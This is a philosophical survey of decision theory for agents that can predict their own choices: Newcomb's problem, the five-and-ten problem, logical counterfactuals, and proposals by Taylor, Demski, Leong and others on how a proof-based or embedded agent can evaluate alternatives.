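An agent needs a description of its choice to predict it. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) asks which descriptions can count as options. Suppose you find a blueberry but suspect it is a poisonous tutsan berry. "Eat a blueberry" correctly describes something you can do, but you would be mistaken to weigh your options in those terms, because the description leaves out the risk of poisoning.

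Schwarz considers a test under which something is an option only if you could rationally become certain of it just by deciding. The test correctly excludes "eat a blueberry", but it also excludes "raise my arms", since your muscles might have stopped working a moment ago. Treating inner decisions as the options, instead of outward acts, doesn't solve the problem, because a skilled marksman can adjust a rifle in thousands of slightly different ways without thinking "I decide to hold it at exactly this angle" for each one. Schwarz proposes that models of rational agents should include "virtual" propositions that correspond to the available decisions without describing them in physical or functional terms.

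For a proof-based agent, by contrast, "A() = 10" refers to a program whose whole text the agent knows, so it can use the text to prove things about its choice. A label that described nothing would presumably prevent spurious proofs. But the agent also couldn't use such a label to prove that a predictor's prediction or a twin's choice matches its own, which it needs to do in Newcomb's problem.

### Changing your mind about what you will do

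If an agent does have probabilities for its options, deliberation can change them. In "Death in Damascus", a traveller must choose between two cities and believes that Death is waiting in whichever one he will choose. As he leans towards Damascus, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so Aleppo looks better. The reverse happens when he leans towards Aleppo. Rabinowicz uses this kind of case to answer Spohn's claim that such probabilities have no use, since we need them to explain why the traveller can't settle. They can also save effort, because an option that looks both unattractive and unlikely may not deserve much thought.

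Brian Skyrms turned this feedback into a mathematical model in which an agent becomes more confident that it will take whichever option currently looks better. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) applies the model to an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem. Let p be the probability that the million is there if the agent takes one box, and q the probability if it takes both. Then one box is worth 1,000,000p and both are worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so one box is better when p − q exceeds 0.001. With a 90% reliable predictor, p − q starts at 0.8.

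Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey hoped deliberation would close this gap. The predictor must have relied on something in the agent, such as its beliefs and desires. As the agent learns about these by introspection, its choice provides less and less additional evidence about the box. When the choice provides no new evidence, p equals q, and EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

Skyrms showed that the agent may never get that far. In his model, the gap p − q closes as the agent becomes certain what it will do. An agent that begins undecided grows more confident that it will take one box until p − q falls to 0.001. The options then look equally good, so it stops, nearly sure it will take one box but still undecided. An agent that begins almost certain it will take both boxes becomes completely certain. Skyrms's agent can therefore reach different results from different starting points,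 just as the five-and-ten agent's choice depends on which proof it looks for first.

Huttegger sees no reason for the agent to stop thinking just because two options look equally good. While its choice is still evidence about the box, the agent has more to learn about itself, so Huttegger lets the gap keep closing however confident the agent is. The agent may lean towards taking one box at first, but it always ends up certain that it will take both. In one version it also becomes certain that the opaque box is empty. Huttegger doesn't claim that the two theories can always be reconciled, and finds that they still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective.

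Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, moves in the other direction. He adds the agent's decision to the model as a separate event with its own effects, and argues that even a CDT agent should take one box. He begins with a puzzle in which a scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours, and you keep the money even if you don't drink it. If you put off the decision until noon, you have no reason to drink. But if you decide before midnight and stick to it, that one decision causes both the scan result and the drinking, and it is worth making. Similarly, an early commitment to taking one box is worth making if it causes both the forecast and the act.

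Spohn admits that it sounds strange to say people were committed to taking one box before they had heard of Newcomb's problem. He compares this to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you held without ever thinking about it. The claim is less strange for a program, because its code already existed when the predictor examined it.

### Certain but still undecided

In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) argues that an agent can deliberate even when it is certain what it will choose. Suppose you are thinking about adopting a child, and a friend whose judgment you trust tells you that you will. You believe your friend, but you haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons the way your friend expects you to. As you come to see them that way, you don't need to forget the prediction, and it only seems better founded.

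Hieronymi distinguishes the question of whether you will do something from the question of whether to do it. Evidence helps you answer the first, and considerations for and against the action help you answer the second. Answering the first doesn't answer the second. If neuroscientists with a chip in your brain tell you that they will make you decide to go for a walk, you can predict the walk, but you won't take it intentionally until you decide to. The prediction can still be one of your reasons for going, since you might decide to go now to get the walk over with.

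This conflicts with Levi's premise that an agent must regard each option as a serious possibility. Hieronymi replies that an outcome can be certain and still depend on your decision, or uncertain and not depend on it, as with a 30% chance of a genetic disease. Deliberation is normally pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on your decision, but knowing the outcome isn't enough to make it pointless.

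A problem arises when people predict that they will do something they think they shouldn't. Stephen White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), accepts that such a prediction can play a role in deliberation but wants to limit that role. In one of White's examples, which Hieronymi discusses, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's confidence eventually, so he tells the secret now, when it will make him popular. White objects that Pierre is profiting from his own weakness. Pierre's reasoning could be acceptable if he used the same prediction but told the secret now because telling it later would do more damage.

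### When the prediction is a proof

The philosophers mostly ask whether an agent can coherently predict its own choice and whether the prediction would be useful. The work on proof-based agents shows what a particular program does when it has such a prediction, and the results support parts of both sides.

Slepnev's agent generally can't prove which action it will take, so it satisfies a version of the weak thesis without having to follow it as a rule. The chicken rule has the same effect in other designs. Huw Price claimed that a deliberating agent has no evidence about what it will choose, and Hájek replies that people usually have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do. But an onlooker with the same code can predict Slepnev's agent even though the agent can't predict itself, so a difference between deliberating and observing can arise in a deterministic program, without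 any special kind of freedom.

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Askell considers the stronger claim that if an agent is free to choose, its choice may sometimes be impossible to predict, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if it doesn't choose at random. A predictor who keeps quiet can still be right about the program that asks for a prediction and then does the opposite, so that program isn't an example.

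The five-and-ten problem supports the weak thesis better than Levi's betting argument does. Levi worries that an agent certain of its choice would have nothing left to rule out. A proof-based agent that is certain it won't take the $10 has a worse problem, because it can no longer tell what the $10 is worth. This doesn't support the strong thesis, which would forbid even a modest guess. But a guess can still do harm. An agent that expects to go right only if a cosmic ray has damaged it has a well-defined probability of going right but learns nothing useful about that path.

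Joyce argues that an agent should evaluate its options without using the probability that it will choose them. This rule identifies the error in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent values the $10 at nothing only because it takes the $5. But Joyce can state the rule because his theory already separates the agent's acts from the states of the world. A proof-based agent would have to find that separation in the source code of two programs, itself and its world, and the world program calls the agent.

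Hieronymi's examples do not address this difficulty. Someone who is certain they will adopt a child can still think sensibly about life without one, because they already have ordinary beliefs about what would happen if they said no, and those beliefs remain meaningful despite the certainty. A proof-based agent, by contrast, has only material conditionals, and it derives them from the same search in which it may also prove what it will do.

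## What are the alternatives if the agent's code allows only one action?

A proof-based agent needs something better than the material conditional for reasoning about actions it doesn't take. In an example from Jessica Taylor, a robot studies physics and discovers that it runs a program with source code A. It believes that it can do X or Y, and it does X. Later it simulates A on everything it had observed up to the decision and finds that A returns X. The difficulty is to say what would have happened if it had done Y.

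The robot remembers that Y seemed open to it. If it could have done Y, there should be a possible world with the same laws of physics in which it does Y. The robot runs A in that world too, so A returns Y there on the same observations. But what A returns on those observations is a mathematical fact, and A returns X. In the imagined world, A therefore returns both X and Y, and a contradiction implies anything. A counterfactual like this one, whose "if" part contradicts logic, is called a logical counterfactual.

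A commenter objected that people consider hypothetical situations all the time by keeping them separate from what they know about the real world. Taylor answered that this doesn't help, because the contradiction doesn't depend on anything the robot observed after acting. Anyone can calculate what A returns, even within the imagined situation. A robot with little computing power might not notice the contradiction, but a more powerful one would.

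### Miracles and mathematics

On the standard theory of counterfactuals, due to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if P had been true, Q would have been true" holds, roughly, if Q is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which P is true. This works much better than the material conditional for everyday choices. But as *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* explains, if P is true in no possible world, the counterfactual is trivially true for any Q, because there are no such worlds to check. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and presumably couldn't have been fish. On the standard theory, it is true that if whales were fish they would behave differently, and also that they would behave exactly as they do. Similarly, if a robot holds its code fixed, every claim about what would happen if it did Y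 is true, so the theory doesn't help it evaluate Y.

Even without source code, philosophers have trouble explaining what it would take for an agent to choose differently. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* explains that if the laws of nature are deterministic, the standard theory implies that a different choice would have required either a violation of those laws or a different distant past. Either answer creates a problem for causal decision theory. Gallow proposed a way to avoid both answers in 2023, but the blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* finds it unconvincing.

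One approach is to define the alternatives as worlds where a small miracle just before the choice makes the agent act differently. In an exchange under *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, Taylor imagines a demon that destroys the universe if it finds a violation of physics. The demon shouldn't affect anyone's decisions, because no violations occur. But a causal decision theory (CDT) agent that uses miracles to imagine its other options has to expect that taking any of them would end the universe.

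A miracle helps the robot even less. It could make the robot's hand move differently from the way A directs, but it couldn't make A return Y. A twin in another room that also runs A would still do X.

### A graph and a search

Soares and Fallenstein tried to make sense of logical counterfactuals, which they call counterpossibles. Some of these seem right. For example, if P equalled NP, so that every problem whose solutions are easy to check was also easy to solve, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. That would still seem right after someone had proved that P doesn't equal NP.

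Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt adapts a common way of formalising CDT. A causal graph has a node for each event and arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, CDT cuts the arrows leading into the action's node, sets the node to that action, and follows the arrows out of it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, this changes the agent's action but not the twin's. They therefore add a node for the algorithm itself, with arrows to both actions. Setting that node to "cooperate" makes both twins cooperate.

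The robot could in principle use such a graph to consider Y, but someone has to draw it. The graph has to show which physical processes run the same algorithm, even if one copy is disguised or written in another programming language. It also has to represent inexact copies. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. For the agent to calculate these values, the graph needs an arrow to the opponent's action from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of chance.

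The graph also needs a rule for how a change in one algorithm affects others. A program that copies the agent 80% of the time clearly depends on it. It is much less clear how changing the agent's algorithm should affect a program that never mentions the agent but tends to agree with it, or another player who relies on a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein had no general account of how changing one logical fact affects another.

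Their second attempt, the proof search behind modal UDT, needs no graph, because the world program already contains everything that depends on the agent. But when the robot looks back, it can prove that A doesn't return Y, and therefore that doing Y would have led to the best outcome on its list. The procedure makes the same mistake about a program that always returns Low. It avoids the mistake when it evaluates its own options, so it may help a robot that is still deciding, but it can't answer the question the robot asks afterwards.

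Soares and Fallenstein considered using probabilities conditional on A returning Y, but that event has probability 0. They would also have to say which laws of logic fail when A returns Y, and what else fails with them. They weren't sure that these questions mean anything.

Scott Garrabrant later conjectured that the lengths of proofs could help identify the real consequences of a false supposition. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* challenges this with a universe much like Troll Bridge. The agent gets 10 for action 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and gets 5 for any other action. The post constructs a conditional that passes Garrabrant's test even though, intuitively, its "then" part isn't a consequence of its "if" part. It argues that we should trust the intuition over the test.

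### Doing without the other world

Taylor proposed two ways to do without logical counterfactuals. One is counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. The only facts are that the robot did X and observed certain things. Before acting, however, it didn't know what it would do, so it could consider conditionals such as "if I do Y, I get at least $5" and take the action with the highest guaranteed payoff, as Slepnev's agent does. Once it has simulated A, every conditional beginning "if I do Y" is true, so these conditionals can't help it choose.

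This explains why the robot remembers having had a choice, but it makes the choice hard to judge afterwards. One commenter wasn't worried, because an agent that knows more is simply "more right", but here knowing more makes the judgment harder, because it makes the onlooker's conditionals vacuous too.

Nonrealism also doesn't stop an agent from becoming sure of its action too early and acting on a spurious proof. Taylor thought it would probably need the chicken rule, and conceded that Troll Bridge would then be a problem.

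### The happy dance

Abram Demski had also been moving away from nonrealism, but thought material conditionals were a poor way to express it anyway. One reason is the happy dance problem. An agent may receive a pile of money, and if it does, it can do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing. It values the money at $1,000 without the dance and $900 with it. It thinks it has a 50% chance of getting the money and would probably dance if it did.

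An agent following UDT has to choose a policy before it knows whether the money will come. Suppose it evaluates each policy by assuming the corresponding material conditional. This rules out the one outcome that violates the policy and scales up the probabilities of the others.

| What the agent assumes | No money | Money and dance | Money, no dance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | $460 |
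| "If I get the money, I dance" | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0 | $400 |
| "If I get the money, I don't dance" | 0.833 | 0 | 0.167 | $167 |

The agent decides to dance because refusing would rule out most of the cases in which it gets any money. But dancing doesn't cause it to get the money, so it embarrasses itself without gaining anything.

One repair is to condition on what the agent's program returns when its input is "money". The program has a definite output for that input even if the money never comes, so fixing the output removes cases with and without money in equal proportion. The chance of money stays at 50%, and the policies are worth $450 with the dance and $500 without it. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, the predictor examines this output, so the agent's policy affects whether it sees the million. But the agent needs to know about such a connection, and the repair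 leaves open how it finds out.

Taylor replied that the agent should already know about the money when it considers dancing, so that it compares $1,000 with $900 and doesn't dance. Demski agreed that this avoids the problem, but noted that for an agent that already knows its observations, "if I get the money, I dance" amounts to "I dance". The special form of the conditional matters only to an agent that chooses policies in advance, and it gives that agent the wrong answer.

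Demski also suspected that the repair gives up nonrealism, because it assumes there is a fact about what the agent would have done with a different observation. Taylor answered that this is an ordinary fact about a program. We can run A on an input it never received and see what it returns, but we can't calculate what would follow if A returned something else on the same input. Demski accepted the distinction.

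### Taking conditional belief as basic

Demski would replace material conditionals with conditional beliefs, so that the agent asks what it expects given that it does Y. The usual ratio formula for conditional probability is undefined if Y has probability 0, so Demski suggests, like Hájek, that we treat conditional probability as basic. If a dart lands at a random point on a board, the probability that it hits the exact centre is 0, but given that it does, we can still be certain that it hit the board. Similarly, an agent that is certain that it will take the $5 could expect $10 given that it takes the $10. Demski claimed that such an agent could avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge.

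If the agent has beliefs about what it will get given each action, it has two options even when it knows which one it will take. But the laws of probability hardly constrain its beliefs about the action it won't take. An agent that knows it will take $5 could expect to get nothing given that it takes the $10, and nothing that happens would prove it wrong, because it never takes the $10.

Demski's betting argument for equating counterfactual and conditional expectations, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, doesn't settle the matter. According to an earlier post, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, the argument covers only actions that the agent might take, and the loss shrinks in proportion to the action's probability. If the robot is certain not to do Y, it loses nothing by holding strange beliefs about Y. MIRI (2021) quoted Demski's view that the problem of counterfactuals was "mostly settled", apart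 from some mathematics, and linked to Alex Mennen's critique of one of the core arguments.

### A different act means different code

Taylor's second proposal, which he calls policy-dependent source code, keeps the other world but makes it consistent. The same code can't produce two different policies, so if the robot had responded to seeing A by doing Y, its code would have been different. It would have had some other code, B, and wouldn't have seen A.

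On this view, the robot's question contains a mistake, because the code it sees depends on its entire policy, including what it would do after seeing that code. The robot assumes instead that what it sees depends only on what it did earlier, so it keeps "I saw A" fixed and changes only what it did next. If the code is B, the programmers wrote B, so something before that was different too. The difference may go back to a random event, the initial conditions of the universe or even the laws of physics. When the past differs, Taylor has chosen the changed past over the miracle.

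The proposal helps with the five-and-ten problem because a proof that A takes the $5 no longer implies anything about taking the $10. An agent that took the $10 wouldn't have code A. Taylor therefore thinks the chicken rule is unnecessary. Troll Bridge could still be a problem if the agent imagines crossing because of an odd special case in its code, since the troll may punish it for having a stupid program.

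Taylor's proposal doesn't determine what B is. One commenter suggested a program just like A except that it returns Y in this one situation, and Taylor accepted this as one version of the idea. Another objected that many programs could serve as B and might give different answers. Taylor agreed, but thought the choice makes no difference in most decision problems.

Demski asked why this was better than keeping the code and imagining that it ran differently. Taylor answered that an agent in a consistent world can reason for as long as it likes without deriving a contradiction. But a consistent world can still be very unlike ours, which worried Demski more.

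### Lucky exception selves

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a left path worth $10 and a right path worth $5, and learns to go left. To consider going right, it has to imagine having code that would make it go right despite everything it has learned. Such code might be common only in worlds where the right path rarely pays $5 and perhaps usually pays $100. The agent would then go right because of the payoff in those worlds, even though the right path in its own world is worth only $5.

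Demski made this more precise with a series of "exception selves". The Nth follows a special rule that makes it go right if it has played at least N rounds and has gone right in at most 1/N of them. Suppose one in ten of the worlds that produce such programs gives far more reward than the real world can. Then, by around N = 10, there is probably an exception self in a high-reward world. Whenever the real agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, that exception self would go right. This makes going right look like evidence of being in the high-reward world, so the real agent goes right too, and keeps doing so until its share of left moves falls below 90% again.

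The agent would therefore go right about one time in ten forever, and earn about $9.50 a round instead of $10. Demski says the agent copies a lucky agent because doing anything else "would prove the real agent unlucky, which would be sad". Demski admitted to playing "fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason, so the argument raises a concern but doesn't prove that an agent would behave this way.

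The agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also treats its own actions as evidence about its universe. This is often sensible, because agents may behave alike if the same process created them or if they found similar solutions to similar tasks. But the agent runs the same risk as Demski's when it considers an action it would never normally take.

Taylor replied that every account has to explain why the agent would go right. The agent might perfectly maximise U, the payoff it means to maximise, and going right might happen to yield the most U. It might be maximising something else, or it might not be a maximiser at all. A logical counterfactual requires the first explanation, which Taylor considers the strangest because going left obviously yields more U. Taylor adds that what the agent thinks it is maximising can differ from what its behaviour maximises.

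Taylor conceded that the other two explanations might also lead to problems. The more exceptions an agent makes, the more evidence it has that an unusual process created it. Taylor also expected the proposal to have much in common with EDT. Demski then found the proposal more plausible, but still expected it to fail because of the exception selves.

Taylor's reply doesn't remove Demski's objection, though it shows that logical counterfactuals are strange too. The agent wants to know what it would gain by taking the right-hand path, and what kind of program would take that path may be irrelevant to that. The agent credits or blames the path for something the path only indicates, as with the kitten in the parasite example. Taylor later wrote that policy-dependent source code works less well than it first seemed.

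### Forgetting what kind of agent one is

If knowing too much about itself leaves an agent with only one option, it could ignore some of what it knows. Chris Leong develops this idea, which resembles Ian Televan's "selective blindness", in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019). Leong starts with "raw counterfactuals", which are consistent alternative versions of a situation. The alternatives in CDT aren't consistent in this sense, because in them a person can cooperate despite always having been the kind of person who defects. They are usually a convenient approximation, but they fail in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has examined what kind of person the agent is.

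When only one action is consistent with what the agent knows, the question of what it should do is trivial. Leong proposes erasing some of this knowledge until several consistent alternatives remain. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows it maximises its payoff can only take the $10. Under this proposal, it forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is then 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p, which is highest when p = 0, so the agent takes the $10 without having to explore.

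Erasure also applies to Newcomb's problem with a transparent box. An agent that sees the million knows that it will take only that box, because the predictor is perfect. Leong has the agent forget both its choice and what it sees. It then compares agents that take one box, which see the million and get it, with agents that take both, which see no million and get $1,000. A remaining difficulty is that an agent that would take both boxes never sees the million, so the predictor must work out how that agent would respond to a description of a situation that can't occur.

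The agent can also forget too much. In another of Leong's examples, taking one box leads to a further choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and taking both leads to a choice between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets that it is a maximiser, it no longer knows what it will choose at the second step, so it can't tell how much either first step is worth. Leong's solution is to compare policies that cover both steps, so that the agent can safely forget that it is a maximiser.

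For the robot, erasure means setting aside the result of its simulation and anything else that reveals what A returns. It can then compare robots that do X with robots that do Y without having to consider an impossible world. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten.

Erasure comes close to how people seem to deliberate, but Leong's scheme is informal and has no general rule for what to erase. Leong wants the agent to forget details that don't affect the outcome. To identify those details, the agent must already know how the outcome depends on the agent itself, which is what it was trying to find out. Leong later came to think that we can't explain counterfactuals without using counterfactuals.

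### An action that uses up the choice

In a later model, Taylor tries to build choice into the logic itself by using linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Linear logic treats formulas as resources, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) explains. In ordinary logic, someone who uses A and "if A then B" to derive B still has A afterwards. In linear logic, deriving B uses up both, unless a special mark shows that a formula is reusable. Taylor compares this to a vending machine, where the rule "$1 → candy bar" means that you can get a candy bar by giving up a dollar.

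Taylor writes the five-and-ten problem as two such rules:

```
TakeFive:  Start → End and $5
TakeTen:   Start → End and $10
```

The agent looks for a proof that leads from Start to End with as much money as possible. The proof is also a plan, and carrying it out means taking the bill. TakeTen gives a proof with $10, and no proof gives more. The agent can't use both rules, because using either one consumes Start.

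So far the model doesn't mention the agent's code. To add it, Taylor supposes that the agent's action always matches what a program M returns:

```
TakeFive:     Start → End and $5 and "I took five"
TakeTen:      Start → End and $10 and "I took ten"
MachineFive:  "I took five" → M returns five
MachineTen:   "I took ten" → M returns ten
```

The agent can reuse records such as "I took ten" as facts. Once it has taken the $10, it can conclude that M returns ten. If a twin also runs M, the agent can conclude that the twin takes the $10 too. But it can't use the connection with M until it has acted, so it can't learn from M's code which bill it will take. Taylor notes that this wouldn't work if M had to answer within a fixed number of steps. The agent could then run M for that long and do the opposite.

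Within the logic, there can't be separate facts about what happens if the agent takes the $5 and what happens if it takes the $10, because both would need Start. But someone building a proof can use either rule. Taylor concludes that the alternatives belong to the agent's map of the world, not to the world. On this view, the robot's question about Y has no answer once it has done X, though it was right to regard Y as available before.

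Leong wasn't convinced that the model explains much, because almost any other formalism would avoid spurious proofs too. Taylor replied that the model is instead meant to show that an agent can have choices, in some sense, and also believe that those choices match the output of a particular program. Leong preferred to say that the agent models the situation as though it had free will, which doesn't mean it believes that it does, just as someone can round every number in a calculation without believing that the numbers are whole.

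Another commenter asked what linear logic adds, and worried that using up facts would make it hard to apply one fact about a program to both a predictor and a physical choice. Taylor's model avoids this by making facts about M reusable. Taylor also listed some advantages over modal UDT, saying that the model needs no infinite proof search, handles decisions with several steps more neatly, and works for agents that don't know their own code.

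These are real advantages, but the model starts with a rule for each bill that specifies what the agent gets. An agent that has to find those rules in the text of a world program still faces the hardest part of the problem.

The linear-logic model changed Taylor's mind about the two earlier proposals. Policy-dependent source code requires a separate deterministic universe for each program the agent might have had, whereas the linear-logic model needs only one universe. Taylor therefore moved back towards nonrealism, though without full confidence.

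### If someone tells the robot first

Under most of these accounts, the robot has both X and Y to consider as long as it doesn't know what A returns. We can distinguish the accounts by supposing that an engineer tells the robot in advance that it will do X. To predict this correctly, the engineer has to run A on observations that include the message.

| Account | Can the robot still consider Y after the message? |
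|---|---|
| Logical graph | Yes, if someone can draw the graph |
| Proof search | No, because anything follows from "A returns Y" |
| Counterfactual nonrealism | No, its conditionals about Y are now empty |
| Basic conditional belief | Yes, but little constrains what it expects from Y |
| Policy-dependent source code | Yes, as the act of a robot with other code, perhaps in a very different world |
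| Erasure | Yes, if it knows what to set aside |
| Linear logic | It could, but the message would then be false |

The last entry follows from an argument of Taylor's. Suppose the agent is sure that M returns five. If it takes the $10, it can conclude that M returns ten, and from that contradiction it can derive anything, including that it gets a million dollars. An agent that maximises its guaranteed payoff therefore takes the $10, which means it was wrong about M. The same reasoning works if it is sure that M returns ten. Nobody can correctly tell such an agent what it will do, so the model has the effect of the chicken rule without an explicit rule.

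People can usually still think about the other option after hearing a correct prediction of this kind. If someone tells you that you will take the $10, you still know that the other bill is worth $5. Of these accounts, erasure explains this most naturally, because you can set the prediction aside and keep what you know about money, without imagining that you have a different brain or asking what sort of universe would have produced it.

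## Can the theory start from the agent's own observations and choices?

The robot got into trouble by finding its source code and then trying to fit a choice into it. Jessica Taylor had earlier worked out an account that starts instead with an agent that can observe, think and act. It treats everything else as a conjecture the agent might refute, including the laws of physics and the claim that the agent is a computer. Taylor calls the account "critical agential". "Agential" refers to the agent's point of view, and "critical" to the philosopher Karl Popper's picture of science, in which we can't prove a general law but may keep it as long as it survives our attempts to refute it.

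Taylor starts with the ability to act, uses it to define consequences, and uses consequences to define physics. Decision theorists usually go in the opposite order. They start with a model of the physical world, use it to determine what would happen if the agent did one thing or another, and treat an agent as whatever picks the option with the best results. In Taylor's account, the ability to choose is a premise. Taylor argues that a theory of decisions would have no obvious point without it. We could still score every action, but there would be no sense in which anyone could choose the one with the highest score.

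### Laws the agent can test

In Taylor's account, a law has to hold whatever the agent does. An agent that believes "I will take the $5" can still take the $10, so Taylor concludes that the statement can't be a law, because the agent can falsify it at will. The same goes for "I will take whichever bill f() returns", where f is a program the agent can run. The agent can run f, see which bill it returns, and take the other one.

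Suppose the agent believes "if I take the $10, I will have $10 a moment later". If this is false, the agent can find out by taking the $10, and if it is true, nothing the agent does will refute it. The agent can also hold such a belief about each bill at the same time, because taking either bill would expose a false belief about it. The agent will take only one bill, but its belief about the other still has a definite meaning, since the agent could refute it, if it were false, by taking that bill instead.

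Taylor explains causes in the same way. "If someone strikes this match, it lights" is a causal claim for an agent that can strike the match and see what happens, but an agent that can't reach the match can't test it. For gravity, Taylor imagines an agent that chooses a height, drops an object from it, and reads a camera's record of the fall. The law predicts the record for each height, so the agent can refute the law for this apparatus, up to the camera's precision, but it can't test gravity everywhere.

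This is close to Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which defines causes by what happens when someone intervenes. Gary Drescher remarked that Pearl's formalism "models free will rather than mechanical choice". Huw Price also wants to tie causation to the agent's perspective. Gallow reports in *Decision and foreknowledge* that Price thinks choices made with foreknowledge of their consequences should push defenders of CDT towards a subjectivist theory of causation.

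In *Comments on A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics*, Chris Leong objects to the first step. Suppose we think a closed box contains a pear, and an oracle tells us we would see an apple if we looked. We can give up the pear theory without opening the box, because looking doesn't change the fruit. But when an agent learns that it would see itself taking the $10 if it took the $10, that is no evidence against "I will take the $5" unless it really does take the $10.

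Leong is right that the statement may be true. If the agent takes the $5, "I will take the $5" was already true. Taylor needs only the weaker claim that the statement doesn't hold for everything the agent could do, but this assumes the agent could do either. A determinist can answer, as one reader did, that an agent can sometimes falsify such a statement and sometimes can't. Another reader pointed out that ordinary determinism doesn't require anyone to know the function that fixes the agent's action, which perhaps only the universe itself is large enough to compute.

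Leong also thinks falsification requires counterfactuals but not agency. A determinist can accept the statement "if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false" without adding that we could have run the experiment. Taylor thought the two statements were roughly equivalent. To find out whether all swans are white or some lake has black ones, someone has to choose to look in that lake. Leong agreed that theories disagree only if they differ about some possible situation, and took this as a further sign that counterfactuals are fundamental. If so, the account may rest on the notion that decision theorists hoped it would explain.

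### Running on a computer

An agent that starts from its own experience has to discover its hardware as it discovers anything else. Taylor imagines a computer C with a camera for input, a motor for output, and a log of all its past states that the agent can read. The agent wonders whether it runs on C. Taylor lists two discoveries that would refute this:

- under some policy the agent could adopt, there is a time when it observes one thing and C receives a different input;
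- under some policy the agent could adopt, there is a time when it takes one action and C takes another.

If no policy would ever produce a mismatch, the agent "effectively runs on C". Taylor adds "effectively" because there may be more to running on a computer than matching it. The definition covers every policy the agent could adopt, including those it never will adopt. It also allows the agent to run on several computers at once, so it handles the case where the agent has exact copies.

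The argument that defeated "I will take whichever bill f() returns" doesn't work here, because the agent can't simulate C in time to see which bill C takes and then take the other. Suppose it has to choose at step 1,000. To learn C's choice by simulation, it must work through C's first 1,000 steps, and since it runs on C itself, each simulated step uses at least one real step. By the time it has the answer, it has already acted. The argument worked against f because a short program can finish well before the agent has to choose. Levi also held that an agent can't predict a choice while making it, but his reason was the nature of rational choice, and the reason here is computing time.

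Taylor considers an outside computer, much faster than the agent, that runs a copy of C and tells the agent what the copy did at step 1,000 before the agent reaches that step. But the message is one of the agent's observations and may affect what it does. The copy has to receive the same message, so the fast computer has to send the copy that message before computing what the copy will do. Taylor concludes that this attempt at a paradox fails unless it is elaborated further.

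However, the fast computer could run one copy of the agent for each possible message. If the agent would take the $10 whatever anyone told it, the copy that hears "you will take the $10" takes the $10, so the computer can pass on a correct prediction. The agent then knows its action in advance without contradiction, because it doesn't defy predictions. Taylor's argument therefore doesn't exclude all foreknowledge.

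Another worry is that the bill now seems to move for two reasons, because the agent chose it and because C's motor picked it up. Taylor answers by asking how the agent could control C's action separately. It might build a circuit at step 500 that will override C's output at step 1,000. Then the earlier decision moves the bill and the later one has no effect on it. If the agent doesn't build the circuit, the later decision moves the bill, so the two decisions never both control it.

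### From beliefs to an act

Taylor's decision procedure for such an agent is subjective implication decision theory. The agent works out what reward its beliefs imply for each policy and follows the policy with the highest implied reward. The theory covers only rewards that the agent can observe, since those are the ones the agent can test.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows it is a computer shouldn't assume that it moves the bill directly. It reasons as follows:

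1. If I choose the $10, C chooses the $10, because I effectively run on C.
2. If C chooses the $10, its motor picks up the $10 bill within a certain time.
3. So if I choose the $10, I get $10.

The same steps show that choosing the $5 yields $5, so the agent takes the $10. The argument uses only the fact that C's choices match the agent's, not C's program.

For the twin prisoner's dilemma, Taylor adds a second computer, C′, with the same initial state and rules of operation as C. The agent gets 10 points if C′ cooperates and 1 extra point if C defects. Both computers receive the same input until the rewards arrive, so the agent believes they will act alike. It therefore expects 10 points if it cooperates and only 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. A CDT agent would imagine changing only C's action, whereas Taylor's agent imagines changing "my action", which its beliefs connect to both machines.

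Newcomb's problem works the same way. The agent believes that the predictor filled the opaque box if and only if the agent will take that box alone, so it expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both. One critic thought an agent that regards its action as undetermined would have to take both boxes. Taylor replied that such an agent takes one, because it treats the contents of the opaque box as a logical consequence of its choice.

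In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Taylor's account can't express this version directly because the predictor's accuracy connects what happens after heads with what happens after tails, and no agent can observe both. Taylor therefore has the predictor make a forecast before the toss and keep it secret if the coin lands heads.

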